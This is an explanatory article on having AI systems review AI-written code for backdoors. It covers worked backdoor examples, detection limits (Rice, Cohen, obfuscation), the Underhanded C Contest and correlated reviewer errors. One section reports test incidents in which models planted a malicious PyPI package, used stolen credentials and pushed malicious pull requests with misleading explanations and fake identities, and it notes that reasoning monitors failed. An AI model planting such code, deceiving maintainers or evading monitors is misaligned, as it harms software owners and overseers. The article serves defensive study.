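# Using AI assistants to detect malicious code in software written by other AI systems

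## The proposal to have AI check AI-written code

In AI code review, one AI system inspects code, often code that another AI system wrote. The purpose is usually to catch mistakes before the software goes into use. AI code review can also guard against the system that wrote the code, with the reviewing system looking for anything deliberately inserted to do harm and reporting it to a person.

Using AI to check AI-written code has become more important because large language models, AI systems that produce text and code in response to instructions, now write much of the software at some companies, and engineers cannot read all of it closely. A model could write harmful code because its training went wrong, or because an outsider tampered with its training or instructions, and few people would be able to notice.

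The *code generator* is the AI system that wrote the code under review, and the *reviewer* is the AI system that inspects the code and reports what it finds.

### A worked example

Suppose that a public library asks a code generator for a function, a small named piece of a program that takes some inputs and returns a result. The function should work out the fine for an overdue book at ten pence a day, up to a maximum of five pounds. The generator delivers this:

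```
def late_fee(days_late, card_number):
    if card_number == 40417:
        return 0
    return min(days_late * 10, 500)
```

The last line charges ten pence a day, up to 500 pence, as the library wanted. The two lines above it return a fine of zero, but only for the borrower with card number 40417.

Suppose also that the generator added the exemption on purpose and the library would never have agreed to it. Those two lines are then *malicious code*, or *malware*, which is code put there on purpose to do something its owner would not accept. They are also a *backdoor*, which is malicious code that stays inactive until a particular input or condition, called the *trigger*, activates it. The trigger here is the number 40417.

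Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. There are 100,000 possible five-digit card numbers, so a tester who tries 50 of them at random has one chance in 2,000 of hitting it. If card numbers had sixteen digits, a billion random tests would have about one chance in ten million. Someone who reads the function sees the exemption at once, which is why it helps to inspect code as well as run it.

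Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a codebase that others review before merging it. The *diff* contains only the lines that the change adds or removes. If the library already had a working function and the pull request only added the exemption, the diff would be two lines long. Nobody could tell from those two lines whose card 40417 is, or whether it appears anywhere else in the library's system.

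A reviewer that notices the exemption can support its report with a *witness*, a concrete demonstration that anyone can check by running the code. For a book 30 days late, the function returns 0 for card 40417 and 300 for card 40418. A librarian can run both cases instead of trusting the reviewer.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and intent

If the generator had written 5000 instead of 500, the maximum fine would have been fifty pounds. That would be an ordinary bug. The program would do the wrong thing and borrowers would complain, but no outsider could exploit the mistake.

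The function as it stands has a different weakness in the line that looks correct, because it doesn't check that the number of days is positive. An input of minus 30 days produces a fine of minus 300 pence, a credit of three pounds. If the library's self-service machine lets borrowers type in the return date, anyone who discovers this can collect money. A flaw that an attacker could exploit is a *vulnerability*, whether or not anyone intended it.

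Most vulnerabilities are oversights, but an author who meant to rob the library could deliberately leave out the same check and write an identical line. Under the definition above, that line would be malicious code, though nothing in the text would show it.

The exemption for card 40417 looks suspicious, but it may be harmless. The library's staff may use that card to test the machines, or the head librarian may have excused a volunteer from fines in an email that the reviewer never saw. The definition of malicious code requires a purpose behind the code and an owner who would object to it, and a reviewer can't confirm either from the file alone. The reviewer can establish that card 40417 never pays fines, but to establish malice, someone has to ask the library about the card, compare the code with what the library ordered, or find out how the line came to be written. A careful reviewer therefore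 reports what the code does and under what condition, and marks the behaviour as unexplained.

### Measuring a reviewer

Four quantities describe how well a reviewer performs. Suppose a software company receives 10,000 pull requests in a year, 10 of which contain malicious code. The reviewer flags 108 pull requests, of which 8 are malicious and 100 are harmless.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
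|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all items under review that are malicious | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
| Recall | share of malicious items that the reviewer flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that the reviewer flags | 100 of 9,990, or about 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are malicious | 8 of 108, or about 7% |

If a reviewer catches 80% of malicious pull requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will raise twelve or thirteen false alarms for each real one, because harmless pull requests outnumber malicious ones by about a thousand to one. If one pull request in ten were malicious, about 90% of the same reviewer's alarms would be real.

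These figures also depend on which AI system wrote the code. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the code generator is than the reviewer. When the gap is wide, the generator may write code whose effects the reviewer cannot follow, so the reviewer's 80% recall on a weaker generator's code does not predict its recall on the stronger generator's code.

### Leike's statement of the proposal

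Jan Leike set out the proposal in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a talk he gave while he was an alignment researcher at OpenAI. He began with a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The method needs raters who can tell good work from bad, but as AI advances, models take on harder tasks while people's ability to judge the work stays the same. Leike expected the method to start failing on tasks too hard for people to judge reliably. He hoped to address this with *scalable oversight*, the use of AI systems to help people evaluate what other AI systems produce.

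Leike's first example was an entire codebase written by a language model. A person cannot reliably evaluate it, because it may contain many subtle bugs and people are not good at finding all the bugs even in code that other people wrote. In Leike's description, a second model reads the codebase and points to a possible bug by naming an input, the line to look at, and the later line where the code departs from what the programmer intended. The person then only has to confirm or reject that claim. In the library's case, a librarian who is told that the holder of card 40417 pays nothing, and which line to look at, can check the claim in a minute. Without the pointer, someone would have to read the whole lending system. Leike based this on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, though he allowed exceptions, such as cryptography.

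Leike also said that although a person can verify a bug the second model finds, the model may not find every problem. He described tasks as a series of levels. People can judge first-level tasks unaided, and second-level tasks with help from an assistant trained only on first-level tasks. He said writing a codebase belongs on the second level if the assistant is perfect at finding bugs, which is a large assumption. At higher levels, the assistant's own work becomes too hard for a person to check directly, and Leike called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem. This problem can arise even with a single bug report. If the only proof of the bug is a complicated test case, someone has to check the test case too, perhaps with another assistant.

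Leike discussed only bugs, not planted code. Part of his argument applies equally to both, because a person can check a reported backdoor much as they check a reported bug, by running the code on the trigger and watching what happens. However, misses matter more with backdoors. Finding nine out of ten bugs still improves a program, but a single remaining backdoor may be all that its author needed. An author who plants code can also choose a form and a place that reviewers tend to overlook, whereas bugs occur by chance.

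### A reviewer that reports and does not act

In the version of the proposal that concerns malicious code, the AI reviewer reads the code, perhaps runs it in a closed environment, and lists its findings. It does not edit the code, merge or reject the pull request, or contact anyone other than the person who asked for the review. That person decides what happens next, or a rule that people set beforehand determines it.

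The restriction limits the damage that a bad reviewer can do. The reviewer may be mistaken, someone may have tampered with it, or it may share the generator's faults. Because it cannot change anything, it can cause harm only through what it reports and what it leaves out. Somebody has to spend time checking a false report, but a witness keeps that time short.

The reviewer's omissions are harder to contain. If a company merges every pull request on which the reviewer has no comment, the reviewer decides what enters the codebase without editing any files. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is one layer of defence among several. Their warning drew on experience with the reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own engineers' pull requests. They wanted engineers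 to regard the reviewer as a support tool that does not replace careful judgement.

### How much code there is to read

The case for using AI reviewers is largely about the volume of code. According to Trębacz and colleagues, autonomous coding systems quickly produce more than people can thoroughly oversee, and the risk of severe bugs and vulnerabilities, whether accidental or intentional, grows as that gap widens. By October 2025, their own review service was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, written by both people and AI systems. At ten minutes each, reviewing one day's pull requests by hand would take more than 16,000 hours, or a full working day for about 2,000 people.

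A single project can also produce code faster than people can read it. Suppose a company has AI systems port a large program to another programming language, and they produce 500,000 lines in ten days with one engineer supervising.

Assume also that a person can read 400 lines of code an hour with enough attention to notice something wrong. Then:

- Reading all of it once would take 1,250 hours, or about 156 working days of eight hours.
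- Keeping pace with the port, at 50,000 lines a day, would take 125 hours of reading each day, which is full-time work for about sixteen people.

The reading rate is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, or under four seconds a line, the project would need more than six full-time readers instead of one supervisor.

A port is easier to check in one respect, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This catches many bugs, but it covers only the inputs in the test collection, and the author of a backdoor would choose a trigger outside it. People can't closely read all the code at the pace the generator produces it. A company working at this speed can slow the generator down, have people read a sample and accept the risk in the rest, or have another AI system read the code. The last option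 depends on whether that system can read code well enough to replace human reviewers.

### Malicious code from models under test

In the summer of 2026, an AI company and a government institute reported that models had written malicious code during cybersecurity tests and tried to get it into software belonging to real organisations and people. The models had instructions to break into a practice target, and the testers had left off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The incidents show that current models can produce malicious code and will sometimes try to place it where nobody asked for it. Because of the test conditions, they don't show how often a model doing ordinary programming would plant a backdoor in its own user's software.

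Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the first of these disclosures on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

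One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the hidden code, which passed the company's credentials to the model, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. A reviewer that runs the code it inspects exposes itself to that code, so it needs to run it in a sealed-off environment.

Anthropic first said that the model had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In a later, fuller assessment, it withdrew much of this explanation, added a fourth incident from January 2026, and concluded that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing. When investigators reran the model from points midway through the incident, with stronger signs that the internet was real, its behaviour changed little, and only unambiguous evidence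 made it stop. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. A reviewer that sees only the finished code has much less evidence than these investigators, who could read the model's written reasoning and repeat the incident with variations, and still had to revise their view of its state of mind.

The same assessment includes a direct test of AI systems as checkers of a model's conduct, though not of its code. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably catch behaviour of this kind. Separate monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the harm as unreal.

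The second disclosure is *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers 122 runs, with seven models, of a hacking exercise for which AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model submitted a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) to a real open-source project. It then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it.

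The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident, but judged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented harm. Here, a person caught the code by reading one pull request carefully, which becomes harder to do as the volume of AI-written code grows. The malicious code reached the project even though the maintainer had not chosen to use a code generator, so AI reviewers can also be useful to people who don't generate code with AI.

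AISI researchers then built a simulation, with no access to real networks or projects, to measure how often models behave like this. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in invented hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be open by accident. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios.

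The wording of the instructions greatly affected the model's behavior. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, it took unsanctioned action in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. These rates are uncertain because GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed flaws in the simulation, and Souly and colleagues think this awareness may have caused some of its behavior. Some runs also ended before the model had got past an early obstacle, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

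The most useful detail in the simulation for code reviewers is how the model presented its work. Its pull requests were often misleading, and some included explanations that concealed the harmful part. It submitted harmless contributions before malicious ones and used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews. A submitter's explanation of a change can therefore be part of the attack, and a human or AI reviewer who accepts it as background information can be misled by it.

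## Whether checking code is easier than writing it

The proposal to use AI reviewers assumes, in Leike's words, that evaluation is easier than generation. For malicious code, the argument has three steps:

1. A correct claim that code is malicious usually has a witness, such as an input that makes the code misbehave.
2. Checking a witness is cheap.
3. A weaker judge can therefore oversee a stronger code generator, as long as a capable fault-finder supplies the witnesses.

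The reviewer is the fault-finder, and the judge may be a person or a weaker AI system. If the argument holds, the judge only has to understand the cases that the reviewer presents, not the whole program.

Many tasks take less effort to check than to do, as this argument requires. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

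The evidence from language models is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. The models' verdicts matched those of human annotators more often than the steps were correct, and the paper concludes that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator it checks. But if 7 of 10 steps are correct, a checker that approves all ten already agrees with the annotators on 7. The result shows that the models did better than approving everything, on mistakes that nobody had designed to get past a checker.

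### Finding a trigger and confirming one

Suppose the library's new staff login contains this function, which decides whether a pass code is valid:

```
def valid_code(code):
    if code == 0x5A17C0DE93B2E846:
        return True
    return code in issued_codes
```

The second line contains a pass code that the library never issued but that lets in anyone who knows it. Pass codes are 64-bit numbers, so there are about 18 billion billion of them (2^64). A tester trying a billion codes a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and about 292 years on average to find the right one. A million machines could try them all in about five hours, but with 128-bit codes they would need about ten million billion years. A tester who is told the code can confirm the backdoor with a single run.

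Reading the function avoids the search, as it did with card 40417. A program can treat one input differently only if some part of its code distinguishes that input from the others, and a reader can look for that part.

A more careful author could hide the value with a hash function, which turns an input into a fixed-length number in a way nobody knows how to reverse. The second line would compare the hash of the code with a stored hash. A reader would still see that some unknown code opens the system, but could not work out which one. The reviewer could offer a different witness, an edited copy of the program in which the comparison always succeeds, to show what the program does after a match. The author could respond by encrypting the harmful instructions with the trigger as the key, so that nobody can read them until the trigger arrives. A reader would still see an encrypted block and a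 routine that decrypts it and runs the result, and could ask why a library login needs either.

A judge can't always prove that code is malicious by running a test. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped design. It used two constants whose origin nobody had explained. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could hold a secret number that made the generator's output predictable. They could demonstrate the weakness with their own constants, but not with the published ones, because they didn't have the secret number. Their evidence was strong enough to justify avoiding the generator, but it couldn't show that anyone had planted a backdoor.

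Checking a claim can also take a lot of work. Some faults appear only when two processes run in a particular order, and an engineer who knows exactly what the fault is may still struggle to reproduce it. False claims take time to check too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes independent research in which AI systems that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in correct, already repaired code. SRLabs, a security consultancy, notes that plausible reports take little effort to generate, but maintainers have to spend time validating them. This is a good reason to require a runnable test that demonstrates the fault wherever the type of fault allows one, since a test can't demonstrate an invented vulnerability.

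The argument also needs a capable fault-finder, and the generator that planted the backdoor has no reason to act as one.

### Wentworth's objection

In his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged the principle that checking is easier than producing. He thinks people take the principle from a class of problems called NP and apply it outside that class.

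A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this Sudoku grid have a solution?" is in NP for grids of any size, because a completed grid proves the answer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that this is still formally an open question.

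Wentworth's point is that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the principle holds there, it shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. He then offered a problem for which he thinks the order is reversed. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, is trivial. Deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general, because no program can give the right answer for every program. Even short programs can be hard to decide:

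```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
```

This program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only when it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and mathematicians still haven't proved or disproved this.

Several commenters on the post objected that Wentworth had changed the meaning of both "generate" and "verify". In NP, generating means solving a problem that someone else has set, and verifying means checking a proof that comes with the solution. In his example, generating means producing any program with the desired property, and the verifier receives no proof. One commenter suggested semiprimes, the products of two primes, as a clearer example. It is easy to make a semiprime by multiplying two primes, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm that a large number is a semiprime, given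 only the number, without factoring it.

Cook's example uses the same kind of number to reach the opposite conclusion, because the checker receives different information. Checking is easy for someone who has the two primes but practically impossible otherwise. A backdoor's trigger plays the same role as the primes, and the author has it rather than the checker.

Proving that a program misbehaves can be easier than proving that it doesn't. For a program that finishes quickly on every 64-bit input, "Does some input make it misbehave?" is an NP question, because one bad input proves that the answer is yes. "Does it behave on every input?" is a co-NP question, which means that a "no" answer has a quick proof, again a single bad input. Many clean programs also have a short proof that they are clean, because their structure makes their behaviour clear, but most computer scientists expect that some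 have none.

### "Send it back"

One commenter accepted the halting example but doubted its relevance. A customer who wants a program that halts, and receives one whose halting depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics, can send it back and ask for another. The commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is too close to six inches to measure easily, the customer can ask for a taller one. By the same reasoning, the owner of a codebase can require the generator to write programs that are obviously fine, so the owner does not need a review method that works on arbitrary programs.

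A critic replied that the halting example matters most when there is an adversary. The verifier has to be right about every possible input, and an adversary will look for a case that fools both the verifier and the person relying on it. Nobody would send such code back, because it would not look doubtful. The critic argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one, and catching fraud easier than committing it, only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. The critic considered it easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure.

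The defender conceded much of this. An attacker can put all their effort into hiding one attack in one place, while someone protecting the code has to spread their effort over everything that might be attacked. The defender answered by applying the principle a second time. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but usually easy to verify a correct claim that it has one, and AI systems can make those claims.

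Another commenter asked how this could ever finish. Suppose an AI reviewer reports a fault, engineers fix it, and the reviewer looks again. When the reports stop, the engineers know only that the reviewer has found nothing more, even if every report was correct and every fix improved the code. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Schneier, 2016) discusses a paper in which Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, made the general point that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

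A clean report can still be evidence. If the reviewer finds most of the backdoors that testers plant, a clean report makes a similar backdoor less likely. How much less depends on how closely the test backdoors resemble what the generator would write, and an adversary would try to reduce that resemblance. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a verifier should accept only true claims, use far fewer resources than generating a candidate does, and keep working when someone trains a generator to exploit it. The paper counts program execution among the few domains where such verifiers exist, and argues that language models acting as judges fail the last condition under enough optimization pressure. By that standard, running a witness is reliable, while a reviewer's report that it found nothing is a judgement that a generator could learn to exploit.

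The defender thought that review didn't have to catch everything, because a meaningful chance of being caught was enough for fraud and would also be enough for work delegated to AI. Whether it is enough depends on how much the generator gains from one success. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each planted backdoor, and the attempts are independent, a generator that plants ten will be caught at least once about 97% of the time. But the first backdoor will get through 70% of the time. A meaningful chance of detection helps against a generator that has to succeed repeatedly, or one that avoids risks because its owner would stop using it if it were caught. It is much weaker protection if a single backdoor could do irreversible damage.

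The defender had asked for examples of vulnerabilities that remain hard to verify after someone has pointed them out, and had seen none. The critic said this was weak evidence, because people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common. The defender answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for faults that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. They can also try to construct hard cases themselves. In software, an attack on the running system can show that a vulnerability is real even if the attacker cannot explain it.

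I think the defender is right about a reviewer's claims, because most disputes about them can be tested in practice. The critic's worry is more justified for faults that no reviewer reports, since there is no claim to test and nobody knows how many of these faults there are. The defender suggests planting known faults to estimate that number, but this works only for the kinds of fault that testers can invent.

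### What Rice's theorem and Cohen's result rule out

Two correct results in computer science limit the detection of malicious code, but they don't rule it out entirely, although people often suppose they do.

Henry Rice published his proof of the more general theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input and on which inputs it never finishes. "Returns zero for card 40417" is such a property. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

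Fred Cohen, who experimented with computer viruses in the 1980s, proved a similar result about them. A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Suppose someone has a detector that always answers correctly whether a program is a virus. An attacker could then write this:

```
def contrary():
    if detector(source_code_of(contrary)) == "virus":
        do_nothing()
    else:
        infect_other_programs()
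```

Suppose a program runs a virus detector on itself and then acts to make the result wrong. If the detector labels it a virus, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector labels it clean, the program infects other programs. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. The same argument applies to other malicious code if the infection is replaced with another harmful act.

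Both results rule out a detector that answers for every possible program and is always right. They don't rule out a detector that may answer "unsure", or one that never misses malicious code but sometimes flags harmless code. The latter could reject `contrary` merely because the program consults the detector before deciding what to do, which is suspicious in itself. The proofs show only that every detector fails on at least one program. They don't show how many programs defeat it, or whether anyone would submit one of them.

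Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, so it doesn't prevent a reviewer from analysing a particular one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which criticised a paper that had applied a similar undecidability argument to advanced AI. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers reason successfully about much larger programs every day. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar position by a different argument. It proves that no universal method of verifying AI safety can be complete, and recommends certificates for individual cases instead.

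The theorem does not apply to programs with limited inputs and running time. A tester could in principle decide whether the library's login has a backdoor by trying every code, but this would take 585 years. In most practical reviews, the time needed for the search matters more than undecidability.

In 2006, programmers debated a version of the "send it back" argument for tools that inspect code automatically. In *Limitations and Evolution*, on the technology site LWN, iabervon (2006) argued that Rice's theorem is not much of a problem for such a tool, because its users want code that is obviously correct, and it can reject whatever takes too long to analyse. nix (2006) replied that these tools often fail to analyse ordinary code too. iabervon attributed these failures to tools not supporting every kind of constraint that programmers rely on. If that is right, a better reviewer would need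 to reject honest code less often. Language models may help because they can use names, comments and conventions that older tools did not use, although a malicious author can make names and comments misleading.

### The cryptographic limit

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu showed in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a reviewer that doesn't have to handle every program cannot always find a backdoor, however skilled it is.

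"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function and a probability distribution over its inputs, and is then given a trigger drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which it received. A class of functions is *defendable* if some defender can tell the two cases apart with high enough probability against every attacker.

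Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed depends mainly on how varied the functions in the class are. A defender with realistic computing power can succeed on any class simple enough to learn efficiently from examples, and on some others, such as small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests. If a technique called *indistinguishability obfuscation* is secure, no efficient defender can protect the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which covers essentially any program that runs in reasonable time on inputs of a fixed length.

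Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it is hard to understand but behaves as before. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one an obfuscated copy came from. An attacker can use this to hide the changed output, and the defender fails even though the game supplies the trigger whenever the function has a backdoor. A reviewer that reads code before release has a harder task because it doesn't have the trigger. If it could reliably recognise altered functions, it could also win the game.

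The result shows that some programs can hide a backdoor from every reader if the programmer may write them in any form, but it does not show that ordinary source code can. Cryptographers have theoretical constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation, but the obfuscated programs are far too large and slow for everyday software, and an engineer who received one in a pull request would notice at once that it was unreadable.

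A strong AI assistant can change the outcome, even if nobody trusts it. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* describes a similar game in which a person with limited computing power can question an AI system that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The person first gets correct answers for a random sample of inputs, then considers all the functions of limited size that fit those answers. For each new input, the AI system has to prove that enough of these functions give the same output as the program under test. If it can't, the person flags the input. The proof uses a protocol in which false claims almost always fail, so the person can rely on it without trusting the system.

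This resembles the argument from witnesses, in that a weak judge uses a strong helper, but the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The trigger has to be uniformly random, while a real attacker would choose it. The AI system has to count an enormous number of functions, and it has to supply a proof for every input once the program is in use. The theorem shows that a weak judge can sometimes oversee a much stronger system in principle, but no existing reviewer works this way.

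### Refusing unreadable code

The cryptographic limit applies only if the owner accepts programs in any form, so a reviewer could avoid it by sending back any code it can't follow. I think this is a sensible default for code that an AI system writes on request. A login page for a library's website doesn't need encrypted instructions, and the generator can usually write a plainer version with little extra work.

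However, some legitimate code is hard to read, including compiled programs and files generated by other programs. Trained neural networks, which many products now include, consist of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret one by one. A strict rule would exclude all of these unless the owner had some other way of checking where they came from.

Unexplained constants cause the same difficulty. Refusing them would have kept out Dual_EC_DRBG, but it would also have kept out DES, a 1970s encryption standard with tables of numbers whose design its makers kept secret. Many people suspected a backdoor because the NSA had been involved. Around 1990, academic researchers discovered a new method of attacking ciphers and found that the DES tables resisted it unusually well. The designers had known about the method and had protected the cipher against it. The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG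 probably weakened it, but a reviewer looking only at the numbers would have had reason to reject DES too.

Whether code is readable also depends on the reviewer. If the generator is much more capable than the reviewer, the reviewer may not understand some of its best non-malicious code, and rejecting that code loses part of the benefit of using a stronger generator. The owner can ask for simpler code and accept that it may run more slowly or do less.

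A more serious problem is that a reviewer can only refuse code that it knows it doesn't understand. If malicious code looks simple, the reviewer will think it understands the code and will let it through.

### The Underhanded C Contest

The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, asked programmers to write code of this kind. Entries had to look clear and innocent while secretly doing something harmful. The critic in the debate under Wentworth's post suggested looking for hard cases in the "obfuscated C code competition". Obfuscation contests reward visibly confusing code, which a reviewer could reject at a glance. The defender had looked at the underhanded contest, where rejecting confusing code would not help.

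In 2008, the task was to write a program that blacks out a rectangle in an image, as an office might do with a confidential name, but leaves enough information for someone to recover what was underneath. John Meacham's winning entry worked on a simple image format that stores each pixel as three ordinary decimal numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Inside the rectangle, his program replaced every digit with a zero:

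| Original pixel | Numbers in the original file | Numbers after blacking out |
|---|---|---|
| White | 255 255 255 | 000 000 000 |
| Black | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

Both results look black on a screen, because 000 and 0 are the same number. But anyone who opens the file as text can see which pixels had three digits and which had one, and can use that pattern to read black writing on a white page. The program has no secret trigger or unusual constant, and replacing digits with zeros looks like a reasonable way to black something out.

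Once someone points out the trick, confirming it takes a minute or two. This fits the defender's report that laypeople can recognise the contest's attacks fairly easily after an explanation. It supports the claim that witnesses are quick to check, but not the claim that a reviewer would find the attack unaided.

Testing could find this one, depending on the test. The program would pass a test that opens the finished image and confirms that every covered pixel is black, and many programmers would write that test. A better test would take two images that differ only inside the rectangle, black out both, and compare the resulting files byte by byte. Any difference means the program has leaked something. A reviewer could run this comparison without spotting the trick in the code, as long as it had realized that the output should not depend on the hidden part.

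The contest doesn't show how often reviewers would miss such code in practice. The judges knew that every entry was malicious, while reviewers normally see mostly harmless code. The entries were also short and written by people, so they don't show how much a more capable AI system could hide. A fairer experiment would mix underhanded entries with honest attempts at the same task, give them to reviewers who don't know which are which, and record how long the reviewers take, how many attacks they find, and how many honest attempts they wrongly flag.

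## Choosing the model that does the checking

A reviewer has to be capable enough to see through an attack, and nothing in its training should incline it to stay silent about what it finds. It is hard to get both in one model, because the most capable models are also the hardest to vouch for. The owner of a codebase has three main options:

| Reviewer | What it is likely to catch | What could make it fail together with the generator |
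|---|---|---|
| A weaker model that people have more reason to trust | Plain backdoors, such as a hard-coded card number or pass code | It can't follow the generator's harder code, and it may have learned from the generator's output |
| The generator's own model in a second role | Most things the generator would recognise as harmful in someone else's code | It has the same gaps in knowledge, and any harmful aim that training gave the generator |
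| An equally capable model from another developer | Difficult attacks, including some that the generator's own model overlooks | Both developers trained on much of the same public text and code |

People trust a weaker model mainly because it is less able to plan a deception and keep it up over many reviews. An older model also has a longer record of use. Using the same model to write and check the code is convenient, and OpenAI does this, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The case for using another developer's model depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the model that wrote the code.

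### Reviewers that miss the same things

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of malicious pull requests. If their misses are independent, 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same pull requests, 20% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the share that each reviewer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they coincide), the share that both miss is:

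*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, both reviewers miss 7.2% of malicious code if the correlation is 0.2, and 10.4% if it is 0.4. The second figure is more than two and a half times the 4% that independence would predict.

Adding more models to a review panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A panel of *n* models with an average correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

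*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten models judging which of two answers was better. Together, the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not remove the shared errors.

These figures come from ordinary mistakes. A generator that plants malicious code can choose attacks that it would miss in review, and a similar reviewer will probably miss them too. The joint miss rate could therefore be higher for deliberate attacks than for accidental bugs.

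### How alike the models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. The 60% can't be used as *ρ* in the formula above, because it measures how often two models' answers matched when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong.

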